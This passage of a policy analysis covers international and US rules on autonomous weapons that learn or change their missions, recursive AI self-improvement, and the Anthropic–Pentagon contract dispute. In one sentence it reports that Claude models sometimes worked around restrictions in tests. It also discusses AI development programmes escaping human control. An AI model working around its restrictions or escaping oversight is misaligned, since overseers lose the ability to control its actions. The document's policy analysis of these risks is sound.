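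The simplest answer is to forbid weapons from learning after approval. The reviewer then examines the same software that the weapon uses in combat, and disguised tanks escape recognition only until engineers retrain it. This seems the best option today for attacks on ground targets, because armies can retrain the software quickly, but it has greater drawbacks in electronic warfare.

Even if the recogniser is frozen, planning software with fixed parameters could extend its own search area (level 4 of the five). Existing law is clearer about this case. If a commander must judge every possible strike before launch, and the weapon can enlarge its search area, the commander must assess the largest area it could reach. If that area has no firm outer limit, the commander cannot make the assessment and should not launch the weapon.

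### Is existing law enough?

The United States thinks existing law is sufficient. At the Geneva talks in March 2026, its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). American officials argue that the law already requires human judgement for distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that people remain responsible whatever the weapon does. They add that a fixed standard would handicap armies whose enemies ignored it. More than 70 states nevertheless supported a binding standard of human control or judgement.

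In *The Law and LAWS*, US Army lawyer Bryan Jack accepts that autonomous weapons will make mistakes, but argues that states have generally managed to use existing ones lawfully. He is right that the law does not demand perfection. But his examples include loitering munitions such as Israel's Harpy and Russia's Lancet-3, which are not known to learn in use. A good record with those weapons would be weak evidence about weapons that change after approval.

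The ICRC agrees that a rigorous review under existing law should already lead to many of the limits it recommends. It wants a treaty partly because states disagree about what the existing rules require, and partly because it thinks those rules leave some humanitarian and ethical questions unanswered. For learning in use, the problem is mostly how states apply the rules. One state could decide in good faith that the tyre update needs no review, while another decides that the whole weapon is unlawful, and neither would necessarily know what the other had decided. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), which takes its name from the provision, pointed out that states have no duty to share their reviews, that no international body oversees them and that there are no agreed standards for conducting them. The text that governments agreed in September 2026 addresses some of these problems, but it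 is not binding.

Disagreement about the law matters more when the law is the only limit on military use of AI. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### What Article 36 does not reach

Article 36 binds the more than 170 parties to Additional Protocol I, which do not include the United States, Israel, India, Iran, Pakistan or Turkey. The United States and Israel review new weapons anyway, but the United States does so as policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind every state. Buchan argues that all states must at least review weapons before fielding them, because the Geneva Conventions oblige them to ensure respect for humanitarian law. That duty is narrower than Article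 36, which requires review from the study stage onward and against all of a state's obligations under international law. Many parties probably fail to carry out the reviews Article 36 requires, since fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct them.

American policy is in some respects stricter than the treaty. The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required new testing after any further change to a system, and did not allow officials to waive the legal review even in an emergency. Taken literally, the testing rule would prevent a weapon from using an untested update in flight. The 2023 version added a requirement that the relevant personnel be able to audit and explain the technology, according to CNAS (2023), an American think tank. But the department can rewrite its own policy much more easily than states can amend a treaty. The White House order of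 June 2026 requires the department to review the directive every year, according to CSIS.

In one way Article 36 covers more than a ban on autonomous weapons would, because it also applies to "means" of warfare. In Buchan's view, these include Israel's Lavender and other software that helps people choose targets. In states that accept this reading, a targeting program that updated itself could therefore need a new review even though it never fires anything. The United States, however, reviews only weapons and weapon systems. An AI that designs weapons or writes their software is harder to bring under Article 36, because nobody uses it directly against an enemy. Reviewers would normally examine each weapon it produced, but not how the AI itself was becoming more capable.

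The law of armed conflict was not designed to deal with long-term risks to humanity. Its rules on attacks protect people from particular acts of violence. The ICRC counts indirect civilian harm in judging proportionality, with no limit of time or distance, but the harm must be reasonably foreseeable and result from the attack. The danger that an arms race or a self-improving development programme might escape control does not arise from any single attack. Some lawyers want reviewers to apply the Martens Clause too, an old treaty provision that appeals to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Buchan replies that states do not treat it as a separate test, and that Article 36 requires a legal assessment, not an ethical or political one. A weapon that reliably hit only tanks could pass that assessment even if the AI that designed it was improving faster than anyone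 could check.

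## What have governments agreed about self-modifying weapons?

Governments have not agreed on any binding rule about weapons that modify themselves. The Group of Governmental Experts' draft still included a limit on self-modification on 4 September 2026, the last day of its talks, but later statements by several delegations suggest that the final report left it out. In November the parties to the CCW gave the Group two more years to write an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

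### China's five traits

One government has proposed a ban that mentions self-modification directly. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and gives the unacceptable ones five basic traits:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
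3. Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its environment and expands its functions and capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

The paper suggests banning weapons that have all five traits through a treaty modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. A weapon either has or lacks each trait, so the treaty would ban one of 32 possible combinations.

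It is hard to think of a real weapon that the ban would cover. An army has little use for a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills anyone in its path, because it would endanger the army's own soldiers. Existing law already forbids such a weapon as indiscriminate by nature. A manufacturer could also exempt almost any design from the ban by adding an off switch, however much the weapon learned.

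The loitering munitions that taught themselves to accept loaded trucks as targets would escape the ban because they still search for a target profile, so they do not kill regardless of target. They would escape it even though they can kill, act alone throughout the flight, may be impossible to recall if jammed, and have learned something nobody expected. They would not clearly be acceptable either, because China's paper requires that people can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. The word "expectations" is also a problem, because a developer who expected the weapon to learn surprising things could deny that any particular change had exceeded expectations. The paper does encourage states to work out more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

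China argues that its narrow approach is the practical one because wider discussions would bring in technology with civilian uses and make any agreement harder to reach. It also argues that autonomy in one part of an attack need not make the attack indiscriminate, and that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences. These are good reasons not to ban reconnaissance drones, but they don't explain why states should ban only weapons with all five traits. A ban on lethal weapons that act alone and learn beyond human expectations would still allow reconnaissance drones.

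On 3 September 2026, China's delegate told the Group that China had made concessions on key aspects, according to the United Nations transcript. China then joined the consensus on a broader definition, which does not require a weapon to kill indiscriminately or to evolve. But that definition only determines which weapons the talks cover, so China could still insist that a ban cover only weapons with all five traits.

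### The limit on changing a mission

The Group's drafts did not single out self-modifying weapons for a ban. The December 2025 draft listed measures that states "should" take to keep autonomous weapons under human judgement and control. One was to ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". The Group expressly included changes made "through real-time machine learning".

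The word "significantly" soon caused trouble. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports objections to it at an online consultation that the chair, Robert in den Bosch, held with observers on 28 January 2026. The difficulty is easy to see in the case of the munitions that search a square ten kilometres on each side. If their software extends the square five kilometres to the east, the area grows by half, which most people would call significant. A 5% extension probably would not count. But if the software made ten extensions of 5% in a row, the area would grow from 100 square kilometres to

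100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163 square kilometres,

without any single step that looked significant. The draft did not settle whether to judge each step or the total, and each state would have decided for itself.

In den Bosch changed the wording on 3 September 2026, telling delegations that the revised text now used "material" throughout because a term such as "substantially" had "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity", according to the United Nations transcript. Lawyers know the idea of a material change from weapons reviews, but they judge it case by case there too, so the new word would not have settled the case of the ten small extensions.

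The next day, hours before the Group adopted its report, Turkey explained how it read the clause, which by then was apparently paragraph 36(d). According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that a weapon could still act autonomously within limits a person had approved beforehand, for example to navigate or protect itself. This is a reasonable reading, since a drone that swerves to avoid a missile has not changed its mission. But it makes the clause depend on how widely commanders set the parameters. If an order authorised attacks along an entire front for as long as the battery lasted, the software could send the weapon almost anywhere without modifying anything. The December draft included a separate measure to prevent this, which confined each weapon to a defined perimeter but set no maximum size for it.

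Delegations' accounts make it doubtful that the clause survived the final evening. The following week, at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference, France listed elements it said were missing from the adopted report. According to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, they included legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's ability to modify its mission parameters. Panama regretted that the report lacked some measures for applying human judgement and control in practice. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that the Group had deleted important paragraphs.

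France named self-modification specifically, and the simplest explanation is that the Group dropped the clause to reach consensus. The wording quoted above therefore comes from the December draft and should not be cited as something governments agreed. However, In den Bosch and Brazil both said the report still contained measures for exercising control, so at least part of the list remained. France may also have meant that the clause was too thin and needed more work by experts.

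### Which changes the clause would cover

The clause is still worth testing because it is the closest the Group came to a rule on self-modification, and negotiators may return to it. Its December wording would apply to the five levels of change as follows.

| Level | Does the clause apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed software | No | The system changes nothing |
| 2. Retraining between missions | No | Engineers make the change and a person approves it |
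| 3. Learning in use | Sometimes | It applies only if learning significantly alters the mission parameters |
| 4. Changing goals or mission parameters | Mostly | Significant changes to the limits need human intervention, but a new goal within the same limits may not |
| 5. Recursive self-improvement | No | The improvement takes place in the AI that does development work, before any weapon has a mission |

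Weapons that learn while in use are the hardest case. The munitions that began to accept trucks as targets did not change the file containing their orders, so on a narrow reading their mission parameters stayed the same. On a broader reading the parameters did change, because the classifier now accepted a new type of target. The broader reading fits the draft better, because classifier updates rarely change a mission file, and the words about machine learning would have almost no effect on the narrow reading.

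An army that accepted the broader reading would have to freeze the classifier or find a way to show that no update could add a new type of target. It could still let the munitions learn to recognise the same tanks in dust or poor light. The clause is therefore more permissive than a ban on learning in use, but harder to apply, since a single update can both improve recognition of tanks and add trucks as targets.

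The phrase "without human intervention" also leaves open what the person must know and how long they must have to decide. An operator responsible for ten munitions might satisfy the clause by approving a larger search area after looking at the request for two seconds. The rule would be much stricter when jamming cut the radio link, because nobody could then approve anything and the munitions would have to keep their original limits. Armies want autonomy most in those conditions, so that is when the clause would hamper them most.

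Whether the clause applies also depends on what counts as part of the weapon system. For example, targeting software at headquarters might add supply trucks to the target list of every drone in the area. If that software is part of the weapon system, the system has modified its own mission parameters, and the clause requires a person to intervene. If it is outside the system, the drones have only received new orders from another machine. The broad definition in paragraph 25, which covers technology "operating together" with weapons, supports treating the software as part of the system, but the Group did not settle the point.

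The draft text does not cover recursive self-improvement on any reading. The December draft required states to take its prohibitions and measures into account when designing and developing weapons, so engineers would have to build munitions that stay within their mission limits. The requirement would not restrict how capable the AI that designs munitions becomes, or how fast, because that AI is not a weapon.

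### Unpredictable effects, reviews and testing

Three other paragraphs in the September draft would have restrained self-modifying weapons. They were numbered 32, 38 and 39 in the 3 September version, but the numbers seem to have shifted by one before adoption, since Turkey referred to legal reviews as paragraph 37.

Paragraph 32 prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. It would have applied to a munition whose learning had no reliable bounds, even if the munition never changed its mission parameters. The United States objected on 2 September that the paragraph was unclear and repeated another one. Its delegate opposed "creating a new prohibition that is already covered by existing prohibitions", according to the United Nations transcript.

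A possible reason for this objection is that lawyers might treat a separate paragraph, including one that only repeats an existing rule, as a separate test. A weapon could then fail that test even if its users had respected distinction, proportionality and precautions. Brazil took the opposite view, that existing law already contains the prohibition, and complained at the preparatory meeting that the adopted report had failed to recognise this.

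Paragraph 38, on legal reviews, first repeated the duty in Article 36 to review new weapons. It then extended reviews to changes that altered a weapon's expected effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets. This extension would have filled part of the gap left by the self-modification clause, because it applied to retraining between missions as well as to learning in use.

Russia wanted to delete the second part, arguing that a legal review already includes such changes. Pakistan replied that reviewing modifications matters more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Pakistan has the better argument, because states disagree about when a software update requires a new review. The Group did not resolve the matter. The United States told the preparatory meeting that delegations had not had time to agree on when and how to review modifications, and France listed such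 reviews among the missing elements.

Under paragraph 39 of the December draft, states were to test weapons in realistic simulations and train the people who would use them. By early September the paragraph also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia said it did not understand how some of these concepts would work in practice.

Pakistan explained the purpose of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. A commander can judge a weapon's expected effects only if its behaviour is predictable, and that judgement is useful only if the weapon then behaves reliably. After an attack, investigators need to trace what the weapon did and explain why. All of this is harder if the weapon learns during use, especially if its changed parameters are lost in the strike.

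The chair removed "explainable" on 3 September. Brazil and Cuba reported the following week that predictability, reliability and traceability had also been removed. According to in den Bosch, the remaining requirement was that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. That principle is sensible, but it gives engineers much less to measure.

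The Group also dropped a paragraph from the December version. It said states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except for small numbers kept for training and countermeasures. In den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that already exist. Austria, Germany, Chile and several others regretted the removal. Without this paragraph, the text barely covers a state that builds and stores weapons able to rewrite their limits but has not yet used them.

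None of the adopted paragraphs is binding. The Group's mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument. Some paragraphs use "must", including the one on legal reviews, but Turkey said it understood the word to reflect only each state's existing obligations. On this reading, the paragraph does not subject Turkey to Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which Turkey has not joined. Turkey added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. A state that fielded a munition able to rewrite its target list might break existing law, but it would not break any new rule from the September report.

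### The dispute over a treaty

Most governments want to go further. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, reported that 156 states voted in 2025 for a General Assembly resolution that called on CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". The resolution (80/57) also mentions the risks of escalation, proliferation to armed groups, and a lower threshold for conflict. The Assembly decides such questions by majority vote, but its resolutions on weapons do not bind states. In the CCW, a single objection can block a proposal that most states support.

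Support for negotiating on the Group's draft grew from over 40 states to over 70 by March 2026 (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of the 128. The larger figures that circulated in November measure different things. The coalition recorded 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, and 130 countries as supporting one in general. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the coalition's director, Nicole van Rooijen, as saying that only about a dozen states are opposed. All of these counts come from a group that campaigns for a treaty, though nobody seriously disputes that the treaty's supporters are in the majority.

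In Geneva, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for the conference to authorise talks on a binding protocol. On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, had called for a strict negotiating mandate. The seven states proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises *Guardian* reporting. The Group had met for only 30 days in the previous three years.

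Supporters of a treaty gave several reasons at the September meeting. Austria warned that different national interpretations could undermine the law, and argued that more discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. New Zealand wanted common obligations that would last. Mexico said the law had to move as quickly as the technology. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, went further than the Group's text by calling for a ban on systems whose functioning and effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Such a ban would cover a weapon with open-ended learning, whether or not the weapon modified its mission parameters.

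The United States preferred voluntary norms. At the September meeting, its delegation asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions each year and specialist subgroups, so that experts could work out how existing law applies. It also proposed that states voluntarily share how they implement the law, to build confidence. This approach could produce more precise guidance on learning systems than a hurried treaty would, but states could ignore the guidance.

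Russia rejected the need for new restrictions. It told the September meeting that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI, that such weapons could significantly reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Even if Russia is right on all three points, its approach would leave states free to reach opposite conclusions about the same learning weapon. Turkey also opposed any step towards a binding instrument. India wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology.

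China supported the continued development of rules and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", but did not commit in September to a binding treaty. European governments differed. France said it could accept a negotiating mandate but was ready to work for whatever could win consensus. Switzerland favoured a treaty that might combine binding and political commitments. Britain praised the September report and wanted to preserve the consensus behind it, but did not join the October call for strict negotiations.

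### The November mandate

The review conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, which Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributes to Russia. It ended a day late, just before five in the morning on 21 November. An all-night session had failed to overcome Russian objections to a treaty mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), another summary of the *Guardian*'s reporting. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from powers including the United States and Russia prevented treaty negotiations.

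The conference instead asked the Group to "elaborate by consensus" an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. The Group will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and states will choose between them only after the drafting. Treaty supporters gain their first mandate to draft an instrument and can argue later for making it binding. The United States gets a mandate of more than one year, as it requested in September, with no commitment to a treaty.

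Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss government called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots objected that the weaker mandate would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Self-modification is likely to come up again in the new talks. France wants experts to work on it, and the United States has said the review of modified systems needs more attention. But the two countries may want different results, since France could accept a negotiated instrument while the United States wants to clarify existing law. Russia has argued that a separate provision on reviewing modifications is unnecessary, and under the consensus rule it can block one again.

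Treaty supporters face a choice between a weaker text that the main military powers accept and a stronger one that those powers might reject. Singapore, which hopes for binding rules eventually, argued that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building these weapons. Those states might accept a narrow limit on learning during use more readily than a general ban on autonomous weapons, because armies already freeze most of the models they deploy. But if France's account is right, the Group could not agree in September on even a qualified, voluntary limit on changes to mission parameters.

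## What other limits could states and companies set?

States and companies have several options besides the Geneva text, but none covers all five levels of change. Rules about weapons can restrict learning in use and changes to a mission (levels 3 and 4). Only rules about AI laboratories would slow recursive self-improvement (level 5), and the main such proposals are aimed at companies, not defence ministries.

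| Option | What it would do | Levels it reaches | Who must agree | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General duty of human control | Forbid force without meaningful human control | 3 and 4, and 2 if approval is a formality | States that join a treaty | Governments read "meaningful" differently |
| Ban on learning in use | Stop weapons from changing how they choose targets during a mission | 3 | States that join a treaty | Armies switch to near-automatic retraining |
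| Testing moratorium | Suspend trials of weapons that learn or change their missions | 3 and 4 | Each state can declare its own | Tests continue in simulation |
| Notification | Tell rivals about major updates and incidents | 2 to 4, but forbids nothing | Two or more rivals | States hold back the notices that matter |
| Pentagon directive | Require senior approval and new tests | 2 to 4 | The US defence department | Exemptions, waivers or a weaker revision |
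| US statute | Put similar or stricter rules into law | 2 to 4 | Congress and the president | Vague terms and exemptions |
| Supplier's terms | Keep one company's model out of certain weapons | None directly | The company and its customer | The customer finds another supplier |
| Pacing rules for laboratories | Delay the use of a much stronger model to build the next | 5 | One government, or preferably several | Military and foreign programmes carry on |

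### Treaties outside the Geneva talks

The Group of Governmental Experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument that any single state can block. Willing states could instead negotiate through the UN General Assembly, where a majority decides, or at conferences of their own, as states did for cluster munitions. No government could veto the text, but the treaty would not bind governments that stayed out. In the two-state game described earlier, a treaty has to restrain the state that worries less about disaster, and that state has less reason to join.

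Campaigners, including Human Rights Watch in *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), reply that a clear prohibition creates a stigma that influences even states outside the treaty. Stigma probably works less well against software. Landmine injuries are recognisable, but nobody can tell by looking at a munition whether it learned in flight.

Human Rights Watch proposes a treaty built around a general duty to "maintain meaningful human control over the use of force". The duty is meant to remain applicable as technology changes. It regulates conduct rather than a particular device, so negotiators would not have to predict what engineers will invent. It would cover police operations as well as war, and software at every stage of targeting, including a program at headquarters that picks targets for many drones.

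Two bans would support the general duty. One would prohibit developing, producing or using weapons that by their nature choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch counts among these weapons complex systems whose machine learning makes their effects unpredictable or inexplicable. The other ban would cover weapons that use data such as weight, heat or sound to select people as targets. Other weapons that select targets would remain legal, subject to specific duties to keep people in control.

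The loitering munitions that learned to attack loaded trucks would probably fall under the first ban, since nobody could predict what they would learn. A munition with frozen software that extended its own search area would breach the general duty, even though it had learned nothing. A development programme could still build ever more capable AI, as long as people controlled each attack. Human Rights Watch wants to protect peaceful technology, as the Chemical Weapons Convention protects peaceful uses of chemicals, so a general-purpose model that helps to write weapon software would probably remain legal.

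The weakness of this design is that the word "meaningful" is vague. Human Rights Watch divides meaningful human control into decision-making, technological and operational components, but negotiators would still have to decide how much attention an operator must give a request to count as being in control. The United States has rejected the term "human control" even in a non-binding text. A broad duty is easier to agree on partly because it leaves such disputes until later.

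A narrower treaty could ban weapons from changing, during a mission, any learned parameter that affects which objects they attack. Most armies would give up little by accepting this ban today. The treaty would need a second rule to stop planning software from rewriting the mission limits, which it could do even if its own parameters were fixed. An army could also get around the ban by retraining the weapon's software at headquarters every ten minutes and having an officer approve each update without looking at it. Requiring every update to pass a fixed test before use would do more good than requiring an officer's approval.

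Electronic warfare would be the hardest case for such a ban. Negotiators could allow a weapon to learn how to jam a radar but forbid it to learn which radars to bomb. That distinction could be hard to apply in practice, because one aircraft might use the same classifier for both tasks.

States could also suspend tests of weapons that learn in use or change their own missions for a set period, such as five years. Any government could declare such a moratorium without a treaty and end it if its rivals did not follow. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also bans testing, but a nuclear test requires an explosion, whereas engineers can test a learning classifier on recorded footage in an office. A moratorium could make war more dangerous if a government that had complied with it then deployed the weapon untested. Suspending deployment while allowing tests would avoid this problem,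 though it would bring states closer to having the weapon ready.

Notification would be easier to accept because it forbids nothing, but it needs a sensible threshold. If every retraining required a notice, an army that retrained ten systems every night would send 3,650 a year, too many for anyone to read carefully. A better trigger would be a change in the types of target a weapon attacks or the conditions under which it fires first. Even then, telling an enemy that munitions now recognise tanks under a certain kind of netting would encourage it to switch to another kind.

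Incident notices reveal less and could help more in a crisis. In the earlier example of two navies in a strait, one navy could explain within minutes that its drone had swerved to avoid a fishing boat. By then the drones might have finished fighting, but the explanation could stop either side from sending warships. At the September talks, the United States proposed voluntary sharing, which gives such exchanges some diplomatic basis. By November 2024, 58 states had also endorsed an American political declaration on responsible military AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

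### How the Pentagon's directive works

The United States can restrict its own weapons without anyone else's agreement. Its main rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, allows autonomous weapons but requires many of them to pass two senior reviews. Under the January 2023 version, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development. The vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition must then approve it before it enters service.

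The directive also comes close to forbidding a weapon to change its own mission. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the attack or obtain more input from an operator. The munition that finds its search box empty after thirty-five minutes would therefore have to stop or request input instead of extending its search to the east on its own.

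A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environments "substantially differ" from those already approved, so that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. If officials approved a learning process with wide limits, the weapon could therefore change a good deal before it needed another senior review. It would still need new testing after changes due to machine learning, under a separate requirement.

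Some weapons are exempt from senior review, including those that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects such as missiles. Aegis seems to qualify when used this way. If Lockheed Martin and the Navy let Aegis install new weights at sea without anyone's approval, senior officials might never review that change, though it would still need testing.

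Little public evidence shows how well the reviews work. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet required one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Either the Pentagon had developed no weapon that needed review, or officials had exempted every candidate. The department has disclosed little since. Congress knows more than the public, because the law requires the Pentagon to report annually until 2029 on the approval and deployment of these weapons. The Pentagon must also tell Congress when the deputy secretary waives a senior review for "urgent military need".

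The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, effectively set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive. No updated text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules. The department must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, but that does not guarantee publication.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, thinks the timetable is dangerous. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that compressed testing or reduced human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also argued an enemy might deliberately deceive hastily fielded weapons into causing an accident, because the United States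 could then lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country. The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, so a faster process need not mean weaker rules, but it also calls for removing barriers to rapid deployment.

### Bills in Congress

Of the bills before the U.S. Senate, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act of 2026* has the most direct rule on self-modification. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 8 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. Under the bill, people would set limits on a weapon's actions, targets, area, time and context, "which the system may not expand or modify without explicit human authorization".

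Unlike the Geneva draft, this rule has no exception for small changes. Software that extended its search area by 5% ten times in a row would need authorisation each time. The bill would require a commander to independently review material extensions and any attack on a type of target not previously authorised. The commander is defined as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. That officer might be too far from the fighting to answer in time. A weapon that lost its radio link could not move on to targets or classes of target that no operator had selected. The munitions could apparently keep attacking armoured vehicles, but could not add supply trucks.

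The bill also deals with weapons that learn. It would require a new review before a variant is fielded if its algorithms differ materially from the approved version, and further testing after any change to a fielded system. Read strictly, the testing rule would stop the munitions from using an update they had made minutes earlier. But the bill encourages automated tests wherever feasible, so an army might argue that a quick check on the munition's own computer is enough.

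Schiff's HALO Act would close one gap in the directive. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon if no mode of operation is intended to be autonomous, while the bill would exempt it only if it could not act autonomously. The Altius drones that Just Security describes can reportedly act alone but wait for an operator's decision, so they would seem to need review under the bill but not under the directive. The bill would still exempt cyber capabilities from its design rules and advance reviews, so neither would cover the self-copying cyber agents that Dubber and Lazar fear.

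Democratic leaders on military policy wrote a more permissive bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in the U.S. Senate on the same day as Schiff's. The bill would make it official policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" while keeping rigorous human oversight. Each approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". If an army retrained its munitions every night, one approval might have to cover more than a thousand versions. The bill appears to compare each variant with a version that officials examined, which would help stop small changes from adding up unnoticed, but it doesn't specify how similar a variant must be.

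The Coons–Reed bill would require testing after later changes and whenever a weapon gained a new operating state. Its review and testing rules include no ban as direct as Schiff's on a weapon changing its own limits. They would also let a senior official temporarily waive an updated legal review during a conflict, when rapid updates are most likely. Even a weapon without continuous human supervision could be exempted from the requirements if the defence secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notified the defence committees, and none of them objected within 30 days.

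The Armed Services Committee based much of its text for the annual defence authorisation bill on the Coons–Reed proposal and also drew on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly's bill aimed to keep people in authority over lethal force. The committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to Arms Control Today, the draft would require ways to intervene or stop a weapon, manual fail-safes, records of how it selected targets, and a central record of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would oversee much of this work, although the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

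Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the Senate draft as essentially banning lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That is much weaker than a ban on autonomous weapons, because the US government treats the meaning of "appropriate" as varying with the weapon and the situation. The draft's clearest limit is that AI could not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which addresses one of the few ways military automation could threaten all of humanity. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the draft would not forbid using AI in nuclear targeting.

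The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter version on 5 June that would leave more to the Pentagon. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, a paper from the American think tank Center for American Progress that apparently dates from October 2026, still urged Congress to include strong limits in the final bill, which suggests that the two chambers had not finished it. Even the weaker Senate text would improve on the directive in one respect, because a later defence secretary could not rewrite that text alone.

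### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also limit military use of its model by contract. Anthropic tried this in early 2026, and the US government's response shows how fragile such limits are.

Hegseth's "any lawful use" order of 9 January conflicted with Anthropic's terms, which included safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon demanded contract changes to remove both safeguards, and Anthropic refused. In February and March, the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. It blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers whose products could expose military systems to an enemy. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* described the feud as ongoing when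 the president signed the June memorandum.

The government is reasonably concerned about depending on a supplier's permission. Soldiers could be in danger if a company disabled a model during an operation, and voters cannot remove a company's managers as they can a government. Anthropic's position also has a practical basis, because Claude models sometimes worked around restrictions in the tests described earlier, and that behavior would be dangerous in a weapon. The company that trained a model is likely to know about such failures before its customers do.

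A contract could address both concerns by excluding fully autonomous weapons from the start without giving the company a way to turn the model off in battle. But the Pentagon objected to the exclusion as well as to the risk of losing access.

The White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade AI systems on which the military depends. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which they are subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. Companies also may not materially modify these systems without the government's knowledge and approval. That rule could prevent a supplier from making unannounced updates, but it applies only to companies and adversaries, so it doesn't cover a model that changes itself.

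Even if Anthropic had prevailed, its limits would have had little effect. Anthropic excluded fully autonomous weapons but seems to have allowed decision support such as the Maven system. The Pentagon could also have used a rival's model, or one with freely downloadable weights, which its developer could not practically withdraw. The memorandum orders agencies to bring in advanced models from several suppliers. Refusal would be much more effective if every leading laboratory kept the same limits, but each would then be tempted to win contracts by dropping them.

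The dispute had more effect in Congress. Arms Control Today links the wave of Senate bills to growing unease over the administration's changes to military AI policy, and Bloomberg Law ties the proposed limits directly to fears that Anthropic's case raised.

### Slowing automated AI research

None of these measures would restrain a laboratory whose AI helps build more capable AI. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter itself sets no limits, but such tools could make a later agreement possible.

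Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September and gave a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories and let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

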